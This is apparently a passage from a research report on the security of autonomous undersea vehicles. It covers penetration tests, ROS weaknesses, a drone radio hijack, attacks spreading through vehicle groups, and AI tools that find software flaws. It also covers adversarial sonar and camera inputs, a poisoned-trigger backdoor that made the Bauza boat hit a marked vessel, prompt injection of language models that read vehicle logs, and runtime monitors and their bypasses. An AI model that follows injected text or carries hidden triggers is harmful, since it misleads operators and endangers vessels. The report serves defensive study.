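The lack of cases is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent, conspicuous hijackings, such as vehicles ramming ships in busy harbours. It is much weaker evidence against less visible ones, such as a hijacking that makes a survey vehicle photograph the wrong cable or a naval vehicle fail to return.

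### The penetration test of SAM

Penetration testers know what they did to the vehicle, so nobody has to guess whether a fault was an attack. Marine Technology Magazine recommends that owners of undersea vehicles hire professional "ethical hackers" to run such tests, but few owners have published the results.

The clearest public example is *Underneath the Surface*, a Swedish thesis on SAM, a small AUV from the Swedish Maritime Robotics Centre (SMaRC). The tester built a threat model, then looked for vulnerabilities and chose several to exploit. Several attacks worked, and the tester concluded that SAM was insecure. SMaRC received advice on improving both the vehicle and its developers' security practices.

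The thesis's published summary omits what access the tester started with, what kinds of weakness the test found, how much control the tester gained and whether SMaRC fixed the flaws. The starting access matters because a tester already on the laboratory's own network has passed the barriers that would stop most outsiders. The degree of control matters too, since an exploitable flaw might allow someone to read sonar files or to replace the mission plan. The result shows that a modern AUV can have exploitable flaws, but it can't be used to estimate *p*, the chance of a successful hijacking.

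SAM is also an unusual target. SMaRC says it weighs less than 20 kg, needs one or two people to handle it and is cheap enough to build in quantity. Doctoral students use it for their first experiments before they need larger craft. In early 2022 engineers were testing its autonomy in algae farms on Sweden's west coast, according to SMaRC's *Successful testing of autonomy on underwater robot in algae farm* (2022).

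A commercial survey vehicle has much in common with SAM, including sensors, thrusters, onboard planning and a computer ashore that loads missions. The two probably differ more in how people use them, since researchers change their code often and need easy access to it, while a survey company wants the same software to work every day. A naval vehicle should have better-protected links and stricter control over who may touch it, but it may also have more suppliers, more code and much more determined enemies. SAM's flaws are therefore a reason to test naval vehicles, but they don't show how secure those vehicles are.

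Other public work on undersea vehicles is similarly limited. *Motion control and Wi-Fi threat modelling analysis* (2022), a master's thesis, examined Wi-Fi attacks on small remotely operated vehicles and scored their severity. *Meet Lea Zimmerli*, from LSTS in Portugal, describes a planned security analysis of the LAUV, another small autonomous vehicle. The analysis would also consider military use, but no results seem to be public.

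### The security of common robot software

Many robots, including SAM, use the Robot Operating System (ROS). A ROS robot runs many small programs, called nodes, which exchange messages. On an AUV, one node might report the depth, another plan the route and a third pass commands to the thrusters.

The original version, ROS 1, has no built-in way to check which program sent a message. *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2026) describes how messages travel unencrypted and how an intruder on the network can pretend to be a legitimate node. ROS 2 can encrypt messages and authenticate their senders, but developers do not always turn on these optional functions. Official support for the last release of ROS 1 ended in May 2025, so a vehicle that still uses it no longer gets routine security fixes from the project.

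For *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018), researchers connected over the internet to a robot in a university laboratory, with its operators' agreement. They could see through its camera and move its neck. The laboratory later told them that certain neck positions outside the normal range could have damaged the robot.

In *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020), researchers attacked an artificial industrial network designed to international security standards. All four attacks worked. The researchers ran their own code on a ROS computer, disrupted communication between nodes, impersonated a control station, and used an unprotected robot to get into the rest of the network. On an AUV, running their own code could amount to write access, impersonating a control station could amount to issuing accepted orders, and getting in through an unprotected robot could amount to an attack through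 a payload module. The study was partly funded by Alias Robotics, which sells robot security and so has an interest in finding problems, though this doesn't invalidate the attacks it demonstrated.

No public survey seems to show how many undersea vehicles use ROS, or how many owners of ROS 2 vehicles have turned on its protections. But ROS is in use under water. *Robot Operating System (ROS) talks underwater* (Costa, Campagnaro and Zorzi, 2025) presents software that connects ROS to underwater communication links, so that people can control vehicles without a cable. ROS could then accept messages from outside the hull as it accepts those from its own network, unless the link checks each message separately.

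A submerged AUV has no internet connection, so an attacker cannot find it with an internet scan. ROS's weaknesses matter most when staff connect the vehicle to a laptop, a ship's Wi-Fi or a rented sensor, because an attacker who gains limited access through one of these can then exploit weak internal security to control the thrusters. The ROS 2 project recognises this danger in its draft threat model, which sets the goal that no unauthorised person can command a robot's actuators, the parts that make it move.

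*Robot Cybersecurity, a review* reports that robot manufacturers take several years on average to deal with a newly found security flaw, and that some leave the problem to their customers. That average covers robots in general, so makers of undersea vehicles could be faster or slower.

### What the Pentagon found in its weapons

American weapon systems have been tested much more extensively. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed Pentagon test reports from 2012 to 2017. Testers had found that nearly all the major weapon systems in operational testing during those years had flaws that could threaten their missions.

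A two-person team got into one weapon system in one hour and gained full control of it in one day. The owners of another system had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

In one test, the attackers rebooted a system, and its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. AUVs also suffer faults that nobody can fully explain, so a hijacking could be mistaken for one. In the model of the attacker's gain, an unreliable vehicle has a higher *t* because its owner will take longer to suspect an attack.

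Some Pentagon officials objected that the testers had access a real enemy would not have. But the testers also had limited time and did not use every method available to a hostile state, so their results could overstate or understate the risk. GAO did not name the systems, so it is unclear whether any were undersea vehicles. Many weapons also have permanent network connections that an AUV lacks during a dive. The finding that applies best to AUVs is that a military customer and a large budget do not guarantee secure software.

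### A police drone hijacked by radio

In 2016 Nils Rodday showed how to hijack a type of professional drone that police forces used, making it accept an attacker's orders. He had done the research as a student at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The drone cost tens of thousands of dollars, but the attacker needed only a laptop and an inexpensive radio chip. Rodday estimated that the attack could work from more than a kilometre away.

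The drone's maker had left the radio command link unencrypted because encryption would have slowed the drone's response. The temptation to leave out security is stronger for designers of undersea vehicles, because an authentication code can triple the time it takes to send a short acoustic order.

Rodday's drone, however, could receive commands throughout its flight, and the attacker could see the result at once and adjust the attack. An AUV that surfaces for ten minutes gives an attacker much less time, and the attacker may have to wait twelve hours to learn what happened. But a false mission plan accepted in those ten minutes would stay in effect after the vehicle dived. An attacker could also change the drone's waypoints, although its pilot would usually be close enough to see it leave its route.

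### A virtual extra-large vehicle

Testing attacks on a 25-metre vehicle at sea would be expensive and could sink it, so Wolsing, Saillard and colleagues built a virtual copy based on the design of MUM (*XLab-UUV*, 2023). MUM's threat analysis ranked attacks without testing them. Other researchers can use and check the virtual copy's public code.

The copy has MUM's ring-shaped network and five modules for sensors, propulsion and rudder, guidance, external communication, and the payload, which is a small remotely operated vehicle. A ship simulator models the sea, other traffic and the vehicle's movements, and a simulated satellite link connects the copy to a virtual command centre. An operator there can load waypoints or send direct orders, which pass through the same chain of computers as on the planned vehicle. The testbed simulates the payload by replaying video and control data recorded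 from a real remotely operated vehicle.

The testbed lets a tester follow an attack from beginning to end. If analysis on paper suggests that a compromised payload might reach the guidance system through the shared network, the tester can try the attack, divide the network into separate zones and try again. Wolsing and colleagues consider this particularly useful because a modular vehicle has little room for physically separate networks.

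The XLab-UUV researchers name penetration tests as a possible use of the testbed and list existing tools that could carry them out, but they have not reported any attack results from it.

The testbed's main limitation in 2023 was that its virtual vehicle could not dive. Wolsing and colleagues planned a diving mode that would cut off radio, radar and AIS, and suggested adding acoustic communication later. They also assumed that operators on shore monitor the vehicle constantly. The testbed is therefore suited to studying attacks on the command centre, the satellite link and the payload connection. Researchers cannot yet use it to test how long a false plan would go unnoticed on a vehicle that is out of contact, when autonomy matters most.

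### Simulated attacks on groups of vehicles

Vehicles that work as a group may pass an attack's effects to one another even if the attacker has reached only one of them. Mustafa and Modares (2018), in *Attack Analysis and Resilient Control Design for Discrete-Time Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed this mathematically. In their model, each vehicle repeatedly compares its own state, such as its position and speed, with those of its neighbours and corrects part of the difference:

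*x*ᵢ(*k* + 1) = *A* · *x*ᵢ(*k*) + *B* · [*u*ᵢ(*k*) + *f*ᵢ(*k*)]

Here *x*ᵢ(*k*) is the state of vehicle *i* at step *k*, and *u*ᵢ is the correction its controller computes. The attacker adds *f*ᵢ through the vehicle's sensors or the parts that move it. *A* and *B* describe how the vehicle responds.

Mustafa and Modares proved that an attack on one vehicle also pushes off course any intact vehicle that relies on its information, directly or through others. The most damaging attack makes the whole group unstable by targeting a vehicle whose information reaches all the others and using a signal that matches the vehicles' own pattern of motion. The attacker does not need to know how the group is connected and can learn enough about the motion by eavesdropping on some sensor data.

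An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Four AUVs travel in a line. Vehicle 1 leads, and at each step each of the others closes half the distance to its proper place behind the vehicle in front. The attacker pushes one vehicle 10 metres sideways per step for 60 steps.

| Vehicle attacked | Vehicle 1 off course | Vehicle 2 off course | Vehicle 3 off course | Vehicle 4 off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
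| Vehicle 1 | 600 m | 580 m | 560 m | 540 m |
| Vehicle 2 | 0 m | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| Vehicle 4 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 20 m |

An attacker's choice of vehicle matters far more here than the strength of the push. Vehicle 2 keeps correcting towards the leader, so its error stops growing at 20 metres. The leader has no other vehicle to compare itself with, so its error grows for as long as the push continues, and the others follow it.

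The followers have not been hijacked, since their software is unchanged and their owner's plan is still in force. But the attacker influences four vehicles by breaking into only one, which raises *n* without requiring a shared software flaw.

The proof assumes identical vehicles with simple, linear equations of motion and a network that never changes. It also leaves out lost and late messages, which are common on acoustic links. Poor communication could slow an attack's spread, but it would also make it harder for the group to notice a member behaving strangely. A real leader should check its course against its own navigation instruments, which would limit the error unless the attacker had falsified their readings too. Mustafa and Modares checked their analysis and a proposed defence in simulations of Sentry, a type of research AUV, not on vehicles in the water.

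### AI models that find software flaws

Finding a usable software flaw once took scarce experts weeks or months. Vignard describes an early attempt to automate the work, a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Machines had to find and repair flaws in their own software within seconds while looking for weaknesses in their opponents'.

AI models now find serious flaws in software that people use every day. In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database program built into phones and web browsers. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

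Similar methods are being tried on robots. *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* used language models to automate penetration tests of a small virtual factory network with ROS 1 and ROS 2 robots. The targets were easier than a well-maintained vehicle would be, because official support for both versions of ROS in the test had ended by the time the study appeared in March 2026.

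In the model, making flaws cheaper to find lowers *c*, the cost of an attempt. In the earlier example, *c* was 0.5 and the expected gain from attacking one autonomous vehicle was 0.48 before costs, so an attack lost 0.02 on average. Suppose finding a flaw cost 0.3 and delivering the attack cost 0.2. If AI cut the cost of finding a flaw by 90 per cent, the total cost would fall to 0.23, and attacking a single vehicle would become worthwhile, with an average gain of 0.25.

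The figure for delivery would still be 0.2. An AI model that finds a flaw in navigation software does not give an attacker someone on the quay who can connect to the vehicle, and it cannot make a submerged vehicle surface. AI could make delivery easier, though, by finding flaws in the command centre's ordinary office software, which is much more accessible than the vehicle.

The owner can use the same models, often with an advantage. The vehicle's maker has the complete source code and can test it before launch, while an attacker may first have to steal a copy or capture a vehicle. The advantage disappears with open-source software such as ROS, because both sides can study it.

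Finding a flaw helps the owner only if someone repairs it. If a fix becomes available at a random time during a 30-day mission, the vehicle will on average remain at sea without it for another 15 days. If the vehicle surfaces for ten minutes every twelve hours, its radio links will be open for about five hours in that time. A web server with the same flaw would be exposed for all 360 hours, so staying underwater most of the time gives the vehicle some protection until it returns for the fix.

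The protection ends when the vehicle returns and staff connect it to a computer. A navy with its own programmers might install the fix that day, but a small survey company whose vehicle's maker no longer exists may have no fix to install. Meanwhile, anyone can now search the same software for flaws much more easily.

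## How does AI decision software change what an attacker can do?

AI adds few new ways to take command of an undersea vehicle. It mainly changes what attackers can do once they have access. They can hide harmful behaviour in a learned model, where normal trials are unlikely to reveal it. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules that engineers write. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the examples well enough.

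### Where learned models sit

The most established use of this software is recognising objects in sonar or camera images, such as mines, rocks or fishing nets. Navy minesweepers already use AI to find and neutralise mines faster, according to the University of Plymouth's *SAIMAS*, a summary of a research project on marine AI security. But the model may run on the ship, where a person can check its results. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of sonar images of the seabed, describes a trend towards running such models on the vehicle itself, so that it can act on the results at once.

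The other uses are mainly experimental. *A selected review on reinforcement learning based control for autonomous underwater vehicles* (2019) covers control software that learns by trial and error how to move the vehicle. It supports using the method under water partly by citing successes with cars and helicopters. *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (Buchholz, Carlucho and colleagues, 2026) combines two models to plan routes. A language model chooses the next action, and a second model predicts how the vehicle will move and therefore how long the action should last.

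Some research vehicles follow written instructions. In small real-world tests for *UnderwaterVLA* (2025), a vehicle told letters apart in 51 of 60 attempts and reached a named object in four of five. The software that plans from these instructions can fail without an attacker. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) tested three language models on a simulated vehicle that lacked the mechanical arm its mission required, and each could wrongly conclude that the mission was fully possible.

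In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) of NATO's maritime research centre in La Spezia propose a more limited role for language models. The models would help staff diagnose faults and adjust plans, while conventional autonomy would remain responsible for control, perception and carrying out the mission.

The harm an attacker can do through a model depends on how the rest of the software uses its output. If the pipeline vehicle's model wrongly classifies bare seabed as a fishing net, the vehicle makes a needless detour. An attacker who alters a learned model that drives the thrusters directly changes how the vehicle moves.

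### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | Access needed | Effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading input | Influence over what the sensors pick up | False or missed detections | While the input is present |
| Poisoned training data | Ability to change the examples before training | Poorer recognition, or hidden behaviour | Until the owner installs a clean model |
| Replaced or altered model | Write access to the model | Anything the model can influence | Until the owner restores a trusted copy |
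| Stolen model | Ability to read the model | None directly, but it helps prepare other attacks | The copy stays useful while the owner keeps using the model |

A misleading input is an image or sound designed to make a model give a wrong answer. For example, an attacker might place an object on the seabed that the pipeline vehicle's model mistakes for a net. The vehicle would go around it and then continue with its owner's plan, so the attacker would have caused an error without gaining control of the vehicle.

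Poisoning happens earlier, while developers are preparing the training examples. Crude poisoning, such as swapping labels at random, makes the model visibly worse, so ordinary tests should catch it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model works normally until a sign the attacker chose, called a trigger, appears in its input.

An attacker with write access can install a model trained elsewhere, without needing access to the developer's data. This gives the attacker lasting control over whatever the model decides. For a sonar classifier, that may be only the labels on objects, but for a learned controller it could be the vehicle's every movement.

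An attacker who steals the model can test misleading inputs on the copy in private until some of them work, though the theft alone gives no control of the vehicle.

### How well misleading inputs work

*Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023), from China's National University of Defense Technology, tested models that identify types of ship by their noise. The researchers had full knowledge of the models. They used two sets of real recordings and made small changes to the spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies vary over time. The stronger changes reduced accuracy by about 70 per cent on both sets.

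That is a large drop, but the whole experiment took place on a computer. An attacker at sea would need to produce a sound that still created the right pattern after echoes and background noise had distorted it. The researchers also counted any wrong answer as a success, and it would be harder to cause a specific one, such as making a warship pass as a trawler.

The 2024 survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* includes an attack on sonar images of the seabed. The attack's false images follow a model of how surfaces reflect energy, so they are probably closer to what a real object could produce than freely altered images are.

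The sea can also mislead a model. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) gives the example of glowing sea life that sets off false optical detections. It adds that defences developed on land often fail under water. Developers struggle to generate realistic acoustic attacks for training, and the normal background varies so much that unusual signals are hard to detect. This variation should also make it harder for an attacker to deliver a precise signal.

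The best recent evidence on cameras comes from harbour defence. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tested whether patterned patches, digitally added to images of an uncrewed boat's hull, could deceive a recognition model ashore. The patches hid the boat in at most 29 per cent of attempts, and in fewer when the attacker knew less about the model. None of the 420 configurations made a hostile boat pass as a harmless one.

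Even 29 per cent may overstate the danger, because a camera takes many pictures of an approaching boat. If each picture were an independent test, a patch with that success rate would hide the boat in five pictures in a row only 0.2 per cent of the time (0.29⁵). The real figure is probably higher, since the same patch appears in all five. Reifschneider notes that physical disguise, such as making the boat look like a fishing vessel, does not require knowing the model.

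### A poisoned model on a real boat

The strongest marine test of poisoning comes from SAIMAS, a University of Plymouth project that ran from December 2022 to December 2024. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, supported it through a defence and security programme. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) attacked the AI of Bauza, an experimental Royal Navy surface craft that the university operates.

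People normally control the boat Bauza from shore. If the link fails, a learned model that detects objects in the camera images helps determine what the boat does next. The boat stops and waits if the model detects any object ahead, and otherwise continues its mission. Bauza cannot dive, but like an AUV, it depends on its model when nobody can supervise it.

The team poisoned the training images so that a visual marker would act as a trigger. On the water, the model appeared to work normally until the marker came into view. It then misclassified the vessel displaying the marker, and the boat ran into that vessel. For the more dangerous tests, the team used a smaller boat with identical AI software and kept manual control of the throttle.

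This test is better evidence than the sonar and hull-patch results, because a real boat responded to a real object at sea. The conditions still favoured the attackers, who could change the training data of a prototype that had no defences against attacks on its AI. The position of the sun affected the result, and salt or water on the camera housing weakened both the trigger and normal recognition. Walter and colleagues left measuring these effects to later work, so the test shows that the attack can succeed but not how often it would.

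The attackers could stop the boat from avoiding a marked object but could not give it a new destination. In the model of the attacker's gain, *t* could be long because the backdoor persists between missions and further training does not necessarily remove it. *n* could be large if many vehicles use the same trained model. However, the attacker must place the trigger in front of the vehicle each time, which would be difficult with an AUV whose camera sees only a few metres.

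### Hidden triggers in learned control

A backdoor can do more when the model itself controls movement. *UNIDOOR* (2025) put backdoors into learned controllers for simulated tasks. One controller completed its task with an average score of 238 while its backdoor was inactive. When the backdoor was active, the controller failed every time and averaged −859, far worse than a controller that acted at random.

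In a simulation, an attacker may be able to change everything the controller senses, but on a real robot the attacker might alter only what the camera sees. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) addressed this problem with printed triggers and tested them on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Its method worked better than earlier ones.

Neither experiment involved a marine vehicle, and both attacks begin during training. They would not work against the PID controller that keeps a simple survey vehicle on its line, because the controller has only three constants and is not trained. An attacker with write access could change those constants, but an engineer could read them and see that they were wrong.

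### Is learned software harder to check?

An engineer reviewing ordinary code can look for an instruction that changes the route on a certain date. A backdoor in a learned model has no such instruction, because its effect is spread across many numbers that mean little individually. Topcu and colleagues add that engineers often lack clear requirements to check autonomous systems against. A rule such as "never go below 300 metres" is easy to test, but it is much harder to define everything that should count as a fishing net.

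Normal trials do not reveal a backdoor, because they measure how a model handles ordinary inputs. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) demonstrated this with a model that identifies types of radio signal. The backdoor's trigger worked more than 92 per cent of the time across a wide range of noise levels, yet the model remained as accurate as before on signals without the trigger.

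If a trigger turns up by chance in one image in a million, a trial with 10,000 images has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Even then, the tester might not notice, because a model that is right 95 per cent of the time makes 500 mistakes in such a trial, and the trigger would add one more. The trial is even less likely to reveal the trigger if the attacker can also change the test images, as the Plymouth team could.

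Searching the training data may work better. Walter and colleagues trained a separate model to find poisoned images. It found 71 per cent of them, and 88 per cent of the images it flagged were poisoned. At those rates, a search of a collection containing 1,000 poisoned images would miss 290 and wrongly flag about 97 clean ones. Those 290 might be enough to keep the backdoor working, so the search is more useful for warning that the data is poisoned than for cleaning it.

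Learned software is therefore harder to check for hidden behaviour, but not in every respect. Serious flaws in ordinary programs can also go unnoticed for years, as Heartbleed did. Testers can run a learned model on millions of images without going to sea, and mathematical methods can sometimes prove that certain changes to an input will not alter the model's answer. *ROSAR* defined two safety properties of this kind for sonar images and used attacks on the model to retrain and improve it. However, a proof covers only the property someone has defined, and the owner is unlikely to have defined one that covers a trigger they never imagined.

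The program around a model can be much easier to check than the model itself. Bauza's software had only two responses to the camera model's output, so an engineer could examine both without understanding how the model recognised a ship. This is also a reason to use runtime monitors, which limit what a vehicle does regardless of its model's output.

### What a file check can detect

An owner can check whether a model has changed without understanding how it works. A program calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's file, and the owner stores it somewhere safe. Before launch, the owner calculates the hash again. If an attacker has changed even one of the model's numbers, the two hashes will almost certainly differ. This check works as well for a learned model as for ordinary code.

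The check has clear limits:

- **It detects** a model that someone replaced or altered after the owner recorded the fingerprint.
- **It misses** a backdoor that was already there. A poisoned model matches its own fingerprint perfectly.
- **It misses** misleading inputs and theft, because neither changes the file.

The comparison is also worthless if the attacker can change the stored fingerprint or the program that does the checking.

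Walter and colleagues suggest hashing the training data as well. That would reveal an image altered in storage, but not one that was poisoned when the developer collected it. Retraining also changes the model's hash, so an owner who accepts each new hash without checking where the model came from could approve an attacker's version.

### Checking one sensor against another

The Plymouth researchers then tested whether combining data from several sensors could expose a deceived model. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) used radar, camera and AIS data that Bauza had recorded off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. Their system raises its confidence in an object when the sensors' readings match and lowers it when they don't. For example, if AIS reports an oil tanker where the radar shows something the size of a buoy, the AIS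 report is probably false.

They measured error as the squared difference between the system's confidence and the truth, so zero is a perfect result.

| Test | Error without cross-checks | Error with cross-checks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | 29% |
| Subtly altered images | 0.50 | 0.32 | 35% |
| Patch in the camera image | 0.25 | 0.00 | 100% |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | 100% |
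| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | 20% |
| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | 29% |

Cross-checking worked very well against a single deception but much less well against several at once. Compressing the picture worked better against subtly altered images, cutting the error to 0.20, but it can also erase small, distant objects that a vessel needs to see. The researchers expected cross-checking to help against poisoned models too, but they did not test this.

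A submerged AUV has neither radar nor AIS. It could compare sonar with a camera at close range, or either with a chart, but it would usually have fewer independent sources than Bauza. An AUV using the same method therefore probably could not match the Plymouth figures.

A second project, SeXTANt, ran from July 2024 to March 2025. According to the University of Plymouth, it examined the computers and networks on which marine AI runs, including remote operating centres, rather than the AI itself. *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology* (Walter, Vineetha Harish and colleagues, 2025), which was part of this work, reports penetration tests on real AI systems, operating centres and autonomous vessels, and combines the results into one case study of how an attack could unfold. Tam's *Securing our oceans* also describes manipulated images that made AI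 mislabel a warship as a person and a submarine as an unrelated object.

Both projects concentrated on surface craft. Their findings about poisoned data and insecure computers should also apply to undersea vehicles, since developers train and load the models ashore in much the same way. The findings about cameras are less relevant to vehicles that depend mainly on sonar.

### New routes or new effects?

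Most attackers have easier ways in than the AI. Changing Bauza's camera images in real time would require access to its onboard computer, and Walter and colleagues judged that anyone with that access could probably take control more simply. They did not test model theft, which they considered unlikely to succeed while the boat was operating and of limited value because the model would be easy to recreate. A patch that works in the physical world needs no such access, but it only causes errors.

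An attacker with enough write access to replace a model on an AUV may also be able to change the mission plan, which is a simpler way to send the vehicle somewhere else. Altering the model is more useful when the attacker wants the vehicle to stay on its route. A mine-hunting vehicle could survey the right channel and return on time but overlook one type of mine. Staff who compared its track with the plan would find nothing wrong.

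This kind of interference could be worth more than an open takeover. In the earlier example, full control of a vehicle for 24 hours had an expected gain of 0.48. If a hidden change to the model is worth only a tenth as much per hour but lasts for 720 hours of missions, the same 0.02 chance of success gives an expected gain of 0.02 × 0.1 × 720 = 1.44, three times as much.

AI adds some routes of attack. People who supply training images or ready-made models can affect a vehicle they never touch, so its owner has a longer supply chain to protect. Bauza's developers, for instance, started from an open-source model and trained it on a cloud service. Model files can also carry ordinary malware, because some formats allow hidden code to run when a computer opens the file. Safer formats exist, and Walter and colleagues recommend scanning files and isolating untrusted models during development.

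Language models could give attackers a more direct route. They are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows text that it should treat only as information. Celi and colleagues propose having a language model read logs, alarms and mission data, so injected text might lead it to give staff bad advice. The model could not command the vehicle, because conventional software would still carry out the mission. If designers let a language model rewrite the mission plan at sea, an attacker might be able to change the mission just by influencing what the model reads, whereas doing so now requires a forged order.

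## Which defences reduce the access or the payoff?

Some defences make it harder to get a false program, mission plan or order into the vehicle, which lowers *p* in the model of the attacker's gain. Others limit what an attacker gains after succeeding, which lowers *n*, *v* or *t*. Ritz and colleagues matched defences to attacks for extra-large vehicles and found that an attack generally calls for several measures at once, while one measure often helps against several attacks.

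### Signed software and mission plans

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The owner keeps the private key ashore and signs files with it, while the vehicle carries the public key, which can only check signatures. If someone moves a single waypoint after signing, the check fails and the vehicle rejects the plan. Someone who captures the vehicle and extracts the public key cannot sign anything with it, which is an advantage over the shared secret keys that protect acoustic orders.

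A common type of signature, however, takes 512 bits. On the 100-bit-a-second acoustic link in the earlier example, it would add about five seconds to an order that takes 0.64 seconds to send. At an error rate of one bit in 1,000, the whole message would arrive intact only 56 per cent of the time (0.999⁵⁷⁶). Short authentication codes are therefore better suited to orders sent through the water, and signatures to files that staff load ashore or send by satellite. The owner can also restrict what each link may change, for example by letting an acoustic modem accept an order to surface or go home but not a new mission plan.

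Signing files does not protect the vehicle if someone steals the private key, because the thief's files pass the same check as the owner's. Stuxnet's creators signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows accepted those parts as genuine. The owner can revoke a stolen key, but a submerged vehicle will continue to accept it until the next contact.

Owners can make the signing key harder to steal by keeping it in a device that signs files without releasing it, and by requiring two people to operate the device. The device will still sign a malicious file if those people give it one, just as SolarWinds signed updates that attackers had altered. An attacker may also send the vehicle an old version of its software that has a valid signature and a known flaw, so the vehicle should refuse any version older than the one it is running. Requiring two people can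 delay an urgent change of plan at sea if one of them is asleep.

### Verified start-up

An attacker who bypasses the signature check, perhaps by opening the hull, may alter the software directly. Verified start-up is meant to catch this. When the computer starts, a small program in read-only memory checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on until the decision and control software are running. If any program in the chain has changed, the vehicle does not start.

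The check happens only at startup. Malware that enters through a flaw in genuine software can run until the next restart, which may be weeks away on a glider. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* therefore recommends that autonomous ships also verify their software while it runs. The first key in the chain is also a weakness because the maker usually builds it permanently into the hardware. In 2023 criminals published such keys after breaking into the computer maker MSI, and owners of the affected machines could not simply install new ones.

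### Suppliers and payload modules

Neither signatures nor start-up checks help if the supplier delivers harmful software. A buyer can ask for a list of every component in a program, including those from the supplier's own suppliers. The list helps the buyer find vehicles with a known flaw, but it will not show a hidden backdoor.

A reproducible build is a stronger check. Two teams turn the same source code into a program on separate computers and compare the results, which should be identical. A difference could reveal tampering during the build, the stage the SolarWinds hackers targeted. The comparison won't reveal malicious code that was already in the source, and a small survey company may never get the source from its supplier.

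The owner can also limit what a bad module can reach. On the pipeline vehicle, a one-way link could send the vehicle's position to the rented chemical sensor and carry nothing back. Some payloads need to send requests, for example to circle a suspected leak. For these, a gateway between the payload and the guidance system can pass only the requests on a short permitted list.

Ritz and colleagues recommend dividing the whole network into zones with controlled boundaries, using either separate cables or software. In a sponsored article for the US Naval Institute (USNI), Jandria Alexander and Mike Morgan of the contractor Booz Allen go further and recommend giving each AI system on a vehicle its own boundary, so that an attack on the program analysing radar could not spread to the one analysing video. Booz Allen sells such work, but the principle is sound. Software boundaries save space and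 weight, but a flaw in the program that enforces them can remove them all. A technician can also bypass a boundary by connecting two zones to the same laptop.

### Limits that the main software cannot change

*Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Siil, 2021), a Johns Hopkins University dissertation, seems to be the most detailed study of a runtime monitor for undersea vehicles. Siil assumes that faults, learned models and cyberattacks make the decision software too unreliable to trust alone, and puts a simpler "resilience module" between it and the thrusters. The module holds fixed limits, such as a maximum speed and depth, and no command reaches the thrusters until it has approved a plan. The module then compares the vehicle's movements with the plan and a chart, and can take over for the rest of the trip.

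A monitor can block a bad command if every command passes through it. If it instead sits alongside the decision software and can only cut that software off, the thrusters may already have acted on the command. That delay is tolerable for a slow rudder but not for an irreversible action. Siil also criticises an earlier safety program for uncrewed vehicles that ran on the same processor as the software it was supposed to restrain, where malware could presumably bypass it.

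Siil tested the module in simulations of a small vehicle taking tourists round ten underwater sights, with three other vehicles touring nearby. Siil ran each of 100 layouts with five safety distances, then repeated everything with revised distances. The module took over whenever another vehicle came too close. At the tightest setting, this happened on six of 100 tours in the first series and 22 in the second. Siil reran those tours with different responses and scored them out of 100. The averages below come from the individual scores.

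| What the module did after taking over | First series (6 tours) | Second series (22 tours) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped and surfaced | 0 | 0 |
| Returned to the pier | 51 | 23 |
| Finished the tour | 91 | 80 |

If a monitor can only stop the vehicle, the owner loses the mission every time the monitor acts, even on a false alarm. A more capable monitor saves most of the mission, but it needs more code, which is harder to check and gives an attacker more to exploit.

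Stopping was not always the safest response either. In at least one case it left the vehicles closer together than turning away would have, apparently because the other vehicle's course was set to pass behind a moving one. In three tours of the second series, there were further near misses after the module took over. The module used the same collision-avoidance method as the software it replaced.

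These scores measure how much of a mission a monitor can save. They don't show that it would detect a hijacker, because the simulations had perfect sensors and included no attacks or faults. Siil had not formally verified the module and left cost out of the study.

A monitor can enforce a limit on area only as accurately as it can estimate the vehicle's position. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* cites drift rates of 0.1 to 1 nautical mile an hour for inertial navigation. After 12 hours without a satellite fix, the error could be 2 to 22 km, and a monitor that did not allow for it would stop legitimate missions near the boundary. A Doppler log reduces the drift, but the monitor then depends on that sensor too. Limits on depth and time are easier to enforce because they need only a pressure gauge and a clock.

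### Backup controllers, human approval and varied software

*Navigating the Uncharted Waters* proposes a related design for surface ships, in which a backup controller with simpler software monitors the main one. If the main controller's commands look dangerous, the backup cuts the main controller's power, steers for the nearest safe pickup point and reports the change to the control station. The backup sits behind a strong barrier, and staff can update it only through a physical port. An intruder who enters through the satellite link might then rewrite the main controller but could not alter the backup.

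Correcting the backup itself requires someone to visit every vehicle, which could take months for a fleet of 50 gliders spread around the world. An attacker in the maintenance workshop can use the same port that is used for these corrections. The proposal also lets the backup return control if the main controller seems to be working again. That makes sense after an ordinary crash but is risky after an attack, because altered software could run normally until it regains control. The paper reports no tests of the design.

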